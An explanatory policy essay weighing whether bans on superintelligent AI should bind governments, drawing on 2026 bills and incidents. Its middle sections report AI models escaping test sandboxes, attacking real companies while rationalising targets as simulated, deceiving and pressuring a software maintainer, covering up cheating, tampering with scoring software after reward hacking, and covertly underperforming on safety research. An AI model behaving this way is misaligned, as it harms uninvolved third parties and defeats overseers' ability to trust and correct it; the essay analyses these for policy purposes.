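# Should a Ban on Dangerous AI Bind Governments as Well as Companies?

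## What a ban on unaligned AI would prohibit, and who might be left out

A ban on unaligned AI is a proposed law or treaty against building AI that its makers cannot control, meaning that they cannot reliably make its goals or behaviour match what they intend. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators have pressed for a ban or a pause since 2023, usually with a handful of large companies in mind. But governments also build AI, buy it and tell companies what to build, so anyone drafting a ban has to decide whether it also binds the state and its armed forces. A government exemption lets state bodies do what private parties may not, and a ban that doesn't mention governments can have the same effect.

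Strictly speaking, a ban prohibits an activity indefinitely, while a moratorium prohibits it until a set date or until some condition is met. Campaigners often use the words loosely, and a single bill can contain both. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill now before the US Congress, proposes a permanent ban on the most capable systems and a temporary pause on the class below them.

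### Unaligned AI, loss of control and misuse

Engineers create a modern AI system's behaviour through an automated training process, rather than writing it line by line. The process adjusts the system's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the difficulty of alignment to this method. Nobody can set the weights by hand to give a system a particular goal, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice.

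The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, has published findings on small failures it calls cheating, in which a model goes outside its task or breaks the task's rules. The institute's research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Larger failures followed in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Human error contributed to some of these break-ins. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner had left the test environments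 open to the internet, and a misconfiguration did the same at Meta.

Loss of control means that an AI system does harm by acting against everyone's wishes, including its owner's. Misuse means that a person or institution causes harm with a system that does what they ask. A terrorist who gets a model to help design a pathogen misuses it, and so does a police state that uses it for mass surveillance. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, drew this contrast in PoliticsHome, writing that a superintelligent system "would not be a weapon a country could possess and wield" and would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also separates the two. Its list of harms has one item on nuclear and offensive cyber weapons and another on AI that its developer, its user or a federal agency can no longer contain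 or shut down.

Solving alignment would remove the danger of losing control of AI but might increase the danger of concentrated power. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, though they add that an aligned superintelligence could give whoever held it unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most proposals set their limit at this level of capability because nobody has a dependable test of whether a system is aligned. The legal definitions differ. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines an ASI system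 without reference to human intelligence, as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

In US federal documents, "superintelligence" may now mean any AI. President Trump announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he was renaming AI "superintelligence", according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026).

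### Training, research and deployment

A ban can apply at several points in an AI system's life, but the usual one is training. Drafters set a training compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model above which rules apply. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. To make these limits checkable, it would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The pause in the US House bill starts at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the treaty's limit but under the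 bill's.

Limits on training become less effective if research into algorithms continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in two years and about 4 × 10²¹ in five, which is below even the treaty's monitoring threshold. They would therefore also prohibit a narrow range of research into AI algorithms, though they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". A state laboratory allowed to continue this research could weaken the limits for everyone without training a large model itself, if it published its results or they leaked.

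Deployment, putting a finished system to work, is the easiest stage to see but the last at which to act. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, the authorities would also have to control every use of it. A rule on deployment could be even weaker against governments, depending on its wording. If "deployment" means release to customers, an intelligence service that trains a model only for its own analysts has not deployed it. ControlAI's drafters close that gap by making it an offence to develop, deploy or operate an ASI system.

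### Who the builders are

Most people picture AI being built by a private company with its own investors' money. The same company may also work under a government contract, to officials' specifications. A government laboratory employs its own scientists on a public budget, and a military or intelligence programme does so in secret, for weapons or espionage. Several governments could also run an international project together. Below, "state project" means any AI development that a government runs, commissions or directs, including its contractors' work.

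Scher and colleagues expect that under current conditions a private company would build ASI, "potentially in partnership with government agencies". They think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear once governments grasp what is at stake, and they name covert state-backed efforts inside member countries as one of the main threats to their treaty. By contrast, they include a single, globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution among the conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions.

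State and private builders are hard to separate because a company can sell a model commercially, supply the same model to the military and submit it for government testing, all in the same week. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release, and he has since announced plans for an "AI Force".

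Suppose a defence ministry pays a company to train a model above the legal limit, using the company's chips and engineers, for the ministry's use alone. If the law exempts the state, the company will argue that the exemption covers its work under the contract. If the law binds the company whoever its customer is, but still exempts the ministry, the ministry can hire the engineers, buy the chips and train the model itself. Which of these happens depends on the law's wording. One bill on military AI before the U.S. Congress applies to AI that anyone develops or uses "by, on behalf of, or shared with" the Department of Defense. That phrase would extend a restriction on the military to its contractors, but in an exemption it could exempt any company that had shared its model with the Pentagon.

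### The possible rules

Leaving aside the details, a drafter has five options.

- Full exemption: the law expressly does not apply to state bodies, or to the armed forces and intelligence services, whatever they build.
- Exemption by silence: the law does not mention the state, and courts or officials conclude that it does not reach the state. In Britain a statute normally binds the Crown, meaning the state itself, only if Parliament uses express words. A legislature can therefore create this exemption without anyone having argued for it.
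- Partial exemption: state bodies may do certain things that companies may not, such as building dangerous models in order to test them, usually on conditions.
- Equal treatment: the same prohibition applies to every builder. ControlAI's drafters chose this and wrote that the prohibitions bind the Crown.
- A ban on states only: the law restricts the government and leaves companies alone.

Legislators write rules that bind only governments when they are worried about misuse, though such a rule seems odd for a danger that companies are currently closest to creating. The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill would bar the US military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, *To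 provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), concerns only the Department of Defense. Neither bill addresses what happens if a company loses control of its own system.

Scher and colleagues would allow narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, for everybody. Because this exception depends on the activity rather than on who is doing it, it is not a government exemption.

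### Who has to choose, and in what order

National legislators deciding for their own territory have to settle what the law prohibits before they can sensibly ask who should be exempt, because an exemption from a rule on product releases permits much less than an exemption from a rule on training. They then have to ask whether the danger depends on who builds the AI, which is a question of fact, and then whether the state has needs that outweigh the danger, which is a question of policy. Drafting and enforcement come after that, though in practice a bill often reaches a committee already drafted, before anyone has asked the earlier questions.

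Treaty negotiators face the same questions, and they also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. A treaty binds states, so each state must then pass whatever laws it needs to stop its own companies.

Whether the national law or the treaty should come first is open to argument. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement. Scher and colleagues doubt that partial halts would achieve much. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries paused together without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and they concede that nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from ASI. If they are roughly right, though, a legislature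 that binds its own military before any treaty exists accepts a restraint that its rivals do not share.

A treaty looks unlikely for now. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt grants that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence, but argues that they would risk losing control of their own military systems by doing so. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

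### From a public statement to bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released the best-known call for a ban, a one-sentence statement, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government covered the release in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public is strongly in favour. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

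The proposal's two conditions make it closer to a moratorium than a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was neither "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures.

The sentence mentions neither governments nor companies. It concerns an activity, so read literally it covers anyone who engages in it. The material around it focuses on industry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, refers to "tech companies" that pursue dangerous technology without oversight and quotes a complaint about "AI corporations". A legislator could cite the statement to support a law that treats governments and companies equally or one that covers only companies. The two conditions give some support to including governments, however, because a secret state project would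 have trouble meeting either. Outside scientists can hardly reach a consensus on the safety of a classified system, and the public cannot buy into a programme it has never heard of. Other advocates had already been explicit about including governments. In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Within a year the demand had reached legislatures. In January 2026 Lord Hunt, a former minister, asked the British government in the House of Lords what plans it had to propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel presented his bill in the Commons in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced theirs in Congress the same month. Neither bill is likely to pass soon. The British government will not back Sobel's, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent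 AI* (2026), and the American one has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

No country has enacted a ban. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 on 4 November 2026 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within city limits, but the mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed the measure. Her reasons included doubts about the city's legal authority and about how it could enforce the rule without monitoring private digital activity (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*).

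## Does the danger depend on who builds the system?

Campaigners who want one ban for companies and governments alike start from a claim of fact. They think that an AI system nobody can control is dangerous wherever it runs, in a company's data centre or a defence ministry's. The argument is short:

1. Nobody can yet reliably align very capable AI.
2. If a very capable system acts against its builder's wishes, the harm does not stop at the builder.
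3. So the builder's identity does not remove the danger.

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium on large training runs and wrote that "there can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries." He thought the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country built it. He considered one exception, for systems trained solely to solve problems in biology, but it depended on a system's purpose rather than its builder, and he was ready to drop it to keep the rule simple.

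He later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would barely increase their power. A footnote adds that "we advocate for treaties under which governments can't build superintelligence, either". The argument depends on that footnote, because a ban on companies alone would leave governments as the only lawful builders of ASI, which would increase their power a great deal.

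A careful builder may well run a smaller risk than a careless one, and a government project could be careful or careless. But if the argument holds, officials can't defend an exemption just by saying that the state owns the project. They would have to show that their scientists can do something companies can't, or that the country needs the system badly enough to accept the danger.

### How well anyone can align AI in 2026

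The break-ins that companies disclosed in July are the clearest evidence that current models don't always act as their makers intend. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, they also used message boards to communicate in secret, violated instructions and covered up cheating. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has a section titled "An ecosystem of misalignment".

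Anthropic's incidents are more informative about alignment, because three models encountered evidence that their targets were real and each reacted differently. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. The oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company in four separate runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the company's systems were real, but this never made it stop. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that everything around it was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The third, an unreleased research model, worked out that it had broken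 into a real company and stopped.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and noted that no model had pursued a goal of its own. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also named two alignment failures: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. "Our models are not perfectly aligned," the company conceded. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then found a fourth incident, from January, and searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another as severe. Failures this serious are evidently rare, but a ban on ASI concerns systems with which a single failure might be catastrophic.

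The writers in Breakthrough Journal, who are sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe, see little evidence in the Hugging Face case that the models acted of their own volition. They worry more about what governments, criminals and others will do with powerful software. They may be right about volition, but the first premise doesn't depend on it. A model that disregards a warning sign and continues its task is outside its owner's control, whether or not it has volition.

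Small failures like these don't show how likely a catastrophic one is. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reported. The company supports its assessment with a chain of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing about it.

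METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. In March, METR had judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be "very low but not negligible" in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage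 Risk Report* (2026).

If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, it won't stay low as they get stronger. A ban would cover the systems that are no longer weak enough to be safe for that reason. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

There is also no agreed way to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and adds that even this is generous. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model behave well or only taught it to pass. Anthropic warned investors in an October filing, ahead of its planned stock market listing, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and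 may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this warning is weaker evidence than METR's review. In November, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on tasks presented as safety research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

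None of this proves that a much more capable system would act against its makers. The research model that stopped was the newest of Anthropic's three, and the company thinks more advanced models may respond more appropriately, though it warns against concluding much from three cases. The first premise requires only that nobody can reliably assure us in advance that such a system won't act against its makers, and on the evidence of 2026 nobody can give that assurance.

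### Whether a government would know how

The argument might not apply to a government whose scientists had a method that companies lack. Government scientists have secretly been ahead before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published the idea, and the agency kept the discovery secret until 1997.

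A government also has powers that no company has. Cotra notes that competing AI companies find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information in private, and that attempts to arrange it have run into trouble. A state could order all of them to hand over their techniques, and would then know more than any single company. This advantage solves the problem only if one of the companies already has the answer, or if their partial answers add up to one, and Cotra describes managing loss-of-control risk as an open scientific problem. Alignment researchers also need the most capable models to study, whereas GCHQ's mathematicians needed little more than paper. Private companies have built the most capable models that anyone knows of.

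A state project would probably also train its systems much as companies do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and software rewards it for success. If a flaw in a task lets the model earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for this and other problems. To find out what such flaws can do, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with the software that scored it. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to that degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

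The company doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, but such cheating leads to misalignment in the same way whoever employs the engineers. Companies already check the training tasks for flaws. A government could hire more people to do the same kind of checking, and it might catch more of them.

The problem could be worse for some state projects. Anthropic says that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this sort of incident because they favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. It also says that it runs these tests without the filters that block hacking in its public models. An intelligence service that trained a model to break into foreign networks would reward the same traits and would have to leave the filters off all the time.

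One public case shows the same behaviour in a system run by a government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. During a routine cybersecurity test in July, its staff found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents ran on Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) described in October, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the extent of the deception surprised the institute, whose job is to study dangerous behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet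 access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do, so unlike OpenAI's models, they had not escaped.

The institute then looked into why it had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

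AISI had not trained any of these models, so its experience can't settle how a state-built system would behave. But AISI was a government body with expert staff and no product to sell, and the models went wrong there in much the same way as they did at the companies.

If a government did find a reliable way to align its systems, a ban on unaligned AI would permit them without an exemption. But most bills draw the line at a level of capability or computing power, so they could still ban an aligned state system. The natural remedy would be to let anyone who can show that their method works build such systems. A government that kept its method secret could hardly show this, so everyone else would have to take its word for it.

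### Who gets hurt

At a small scale, the second premise is already true. The people harmed by the July incidents had nothing to do with the tests. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model had no information about, and the model then took that company's credentials. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

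There is no comparable evidence at a large scale, since nobody has built ASI. The argument is that the owner usually has the best chance of stopping a system, because it knows where the computers are, controls the power supply and can read the logs. If a system were capable enough to defeat its owner, everyone else would be in a worse position to contain it. Cotra expects that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes her, cautions that many of the premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested.

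Doubting that loss of control will ever happen, or thinking it is decades away, is a reason to oppose a ban altogether, not to exempt governments from it. Anyone who supports a ban on companies because of loss of control has already accepted both premises, and can't drop them when a ministry builds the system. Something particular to the builder, such as a better way to align the system or lock it up, could justify different treatment.

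A defence ministry might well claim that it can contain a dangerous system by keeping it in a guarded bunker with no outside connection. Such a system is surely safer than one on the open internet, but the events of 2026 suggest three ways containment could fail. OpenAI sealed its test environment, and its models got out. Anthropic thought its environments were sealed when they were not; the earliest incident dates from January, and the company began to look only in July. AISI deliberately allowed an outside connection because a realistic test required one. A military would find it hardest to resist doing the same, because an AI system that can't reach any network can't defend one. Even in a bunker, the system produces advice, designs and computer code that people outside will use.

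Other countries would have little protection against a system that escaped. The British government rejected a proposal by members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. The same limits that weaken the case for a British off switch give Britain a reason to care what foreign governments build.

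### The comparison with nuclear weapons

No country lets its citizens own nuclear weapons, yet nine states have them, and few people consider this a double standard. If governments may keep weapons that can destroy cities, it might seem odd to deny them an AI system just because companies may not build one.

The rule for nuclear weapons makes sense because most of the danger comes from the intentions of whoever controls them. A warhead does not choose a target or resist the technicians who dismantle it. It is therefore reasonable to keep warheads away from people who might set them off, and to leave them with an institution that has a chain of command and a country to lose. Deterrence also depends on this control, since a state can threaten to fire only because it can also choose not to.

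Even with nuclear weapons, the danger doesn't depend entirely on the owner's intent. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. American designers must now keep the chance of a significant nuclear yield below one in a million if a weapon's conventional explosive goes off at any single point. They can aim for such a figure because physicists understand how a bomb works. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for an AI system that might resist its owner.

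The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't hold for unaligned AI. An owner's good intentions don't help if the system won't follow them, and a government can't deter anyone with a system it can't hold back. Checking who the owner is therefore doesn't reduce this danger, although it does a great deal for nuclear safety.

Restricting who can use a model does help against misuse. If the worry is that a terrorist will get an obedient model to design a pathogen, legislators can sensibly keep the model from the public and let a government biodefence laboratory use it, just as some laboratories may hold dangerous viruses. This assumes that the government won't misuse the model itself. A statute could therefore exempt state bodies from a rule about misuse but bind them by a rule about loss of control. The amendment filed with the House Rules Committee already lists the two kinds of harm separately,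 which would make such a split easy to write.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book also compares AI to nuclear weapons, but to argue that limits on AI research need not intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do, because cutting-edge AI still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. That argument doesn't imply that some states should keep a technology they deny to everyone else. Chemical and biological weapons are a better precedent on that question, because the treaties against them forbid governments to make them. Biological weapons are the closest to unaligned AI, because a contagious pathogen spreads regardless of the plans of whoever released it.

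### If researchers solve alignment

Many people expect researchers to solve alignment, perhaps with the help of AI itself. If they do, the first premise becomes false, and it matters a great deal who holds the technology. A very capable system that obeys its owner is far more like a nuclear weapon, and arguments for leaving it to the state, or for keeping it from the state, would then have to treat it as a weapon its owner can control.

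This expectation doesn't support exempting governments in the meantime. Someone who believes the alignment problem is practically solved has no reason to ban companies either, at least because of loss of control. Someone who thinks the solution is a few years off has a reason to prefer a moratorium that ends for every builder when the solution arrives. Optimism about alignment supports an exemption for governments only if one believes that they in particular will have the solution first.

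Confidence that alignment will work can also leave more risk than people suppose. To use invented numbers, imagine an official who is 80% sure that it will work by the time a project finishes, and who sees a 20% chance of losing control of the system if it doesn't. The official's overall estimate of the chance of losing control is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and few ministers would approve a nuclear reactor with that chance of disaster.

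### A worked example

The same 4% can help compare different rules. Suppose that six projects around the world are trying to build very capable AI, each with a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and that the risks are independent. These figures, too, are made up. The chance that all six avoid catastrophe is 0.96⁶, or about 78%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22%. In general, with *n* projects at a risk of *p* each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

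| Rule | Projects left | Risk of each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 6 | 4% | 22% |
| Ban that exempts one government | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Ban that exempts three governments, which do not race | 3 | 4% | 12% |
| Ban that exempts three governments, which race | 3 | 8% | 22% |
| Ban that exempts three governments, all very careful | 3 | 1.7% | 5% |

In the second row, a ban that exempts one government removes more than four-fifths of the risk, which supports the case for an exemption. If the alternative is no ban at all, a legislator who cares only about loss of control should accept the exemption. A universal ban that everyone obeyed would reduce the risk to zero.

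An exemption is hard to limit to one country. If three rival governments are exempt, and each runs an 8% risk because it cuts corners to win the race, the total risk is 1 − 0.92³, or again about 22%, so shutting down every private project would have made the world no safer. To hold the total for three governments to 5%, each would have to keep its risk below about 1.7%, less than half the risk each company was running.

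This model leaves out a great deal. The writers in Breakthrough Journal distrust seemingly precise figures for the risk of catastrophe, and they would be right to distrust these as predictions, since they are useful only for comparing rules. The model also treats each project as a single attempt. If an exempt government trained a new system every year, with a new 4% risk each time, the total risk would reach about 18% after five years. And the model assumes that a ban ends the private projects, when some might continue as contractors to the exempt government. One exemption could then cover several projects.

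The most doubtful assumption is that the projects' risks are independent. AISI's researchers found similar failures in models from different companies, which suggests that some of the risk comes from methods that all developers use. If half of each project's 4% came from a common flaw that would affect either all of them or none, the total for six projects would be about 13% instead of 22%. If all of it did, the total would be 4% whether there were six projects or one, so closing five companies and exempting one government would not reduce the risk. Correlated risks lower the estimated danger without a ban, but they also weaken the case for an exemption, because the exempt project would still carry the shared flaw.

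The 8% is also an assumption. Rival governments might race harder than it implies, or hardly at all. A government that asks for an exemption will usually say the race has already started and that it can't risk losing.

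## The national security case for exempting governments

If a legislature bans everyone on its territory, including the armed forces, from building very capable AI while a rival country carries on, the rival may gain an economic and military advantage that the first country never makes up. An exemption would let the state keep building in guarded facilities while companies stop. The country would then have fewer developers to worry about and could still compete with its rival.

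### The fear of falling behind

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. His essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider this premise essential to the case for racing. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he doubted that a start-up could manage it or keep it from Chinese spies.

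Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead could make AI safer. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead, spending extra time on alignment and still finishing first. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, the United States has little extra time to spend on alignment.

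Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A ban that bound the government would have outlawed what Aschenbrenner and the commission wanted, though neither was discussing a ban.

Critics of a ban have since used the same reasoning. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a halt by the US alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Some people who favour restraint share this worry. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic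 but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to slow AI down, but one of his main concerns about doing so is unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

An exemption addresses this fear only if the government uses it to build AI. Companies build the most capable models, so a government that shut those companies down would have to hire their researchers, take over their data centres and train the next models itself. Otherwise the country would fall behind, as it would under a ban without an exemption. Defending an exemption on these grounds therefore means defending a large state project, much like the one the commission proposed.

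### Understanding and countering what others build

A government might also argue that it can't defend against systems it has never seen. The Business Times' *Trump proposes ‘AI Force’ amid rogue-agent fears but rejects new regulations* reports that US Cyber Command is experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models to find weaknesses in adversaries' networks and to help patch American infrastructure. The British government says the AI Security Institute's work helps it "understand and prepare for" the risks, but the institute depends on what companies choose to show it. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had supplied Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations and had withheld it from the institute. A British official could reasonably conclude that the country needs its own models.

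This is a good reason to let governments study and use powerful models, but a weaker reason to let them build superintelligence. Cyber Command and the institute work with existing models, which a ban on superintelligence might not affect. A system its owner can't control would also be a poor defence against anyone else's. Countering a rival would justify building superintelligence only if nothing less could stop the rival's system and the government could control its own.

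### Whether an exemption would help a ban pass

An exemption might also be needed to get a ban through a legislature. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the same hazardous capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They don't propose exempting defence, but their argument suggests that a ban that did so would meet less resistance. European governments have already made such exemptions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention of the same year excludes national defence.

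Those laws mostly regulate products and uses, so their exemptions leave a smaller gap than an exemption from a ban on ASI would. An exemption also wins over only opponents who object to binding the armed forces, and the governments that matter most have been giving other reasons for their opposition.

### What governments said in late 2026

President Trump opposes slowing the AI industry at all. When he proposed an "AI Force" on 19 September, he promised not to "hinder or stifle" AI's growth and described fears of the destruction it might cause as a hoax, according to Zee News' *We cant lose to China*. His attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that week that the country must not lose the race to China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a pause "would hand the frontier to China". Exempting the Pentagon from a ban wouldn't answer these objections, which are mainly about stopping American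 companies.

The AI Force became an interagency committee called the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the defence secretary is a member. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The White House has released few details, but none of the committee's publicly described tasks involves building models.

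The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, and the official in charge said it would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure "decisive military superiority". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that federal agencies now use the term for all AI, so the new name doesn't mean that the government is pursuing superintelligence in the usual sense. The office's existing programmes carry on as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The US government wants military superiority through AI, but it hasn't announced a state project to build ASI.

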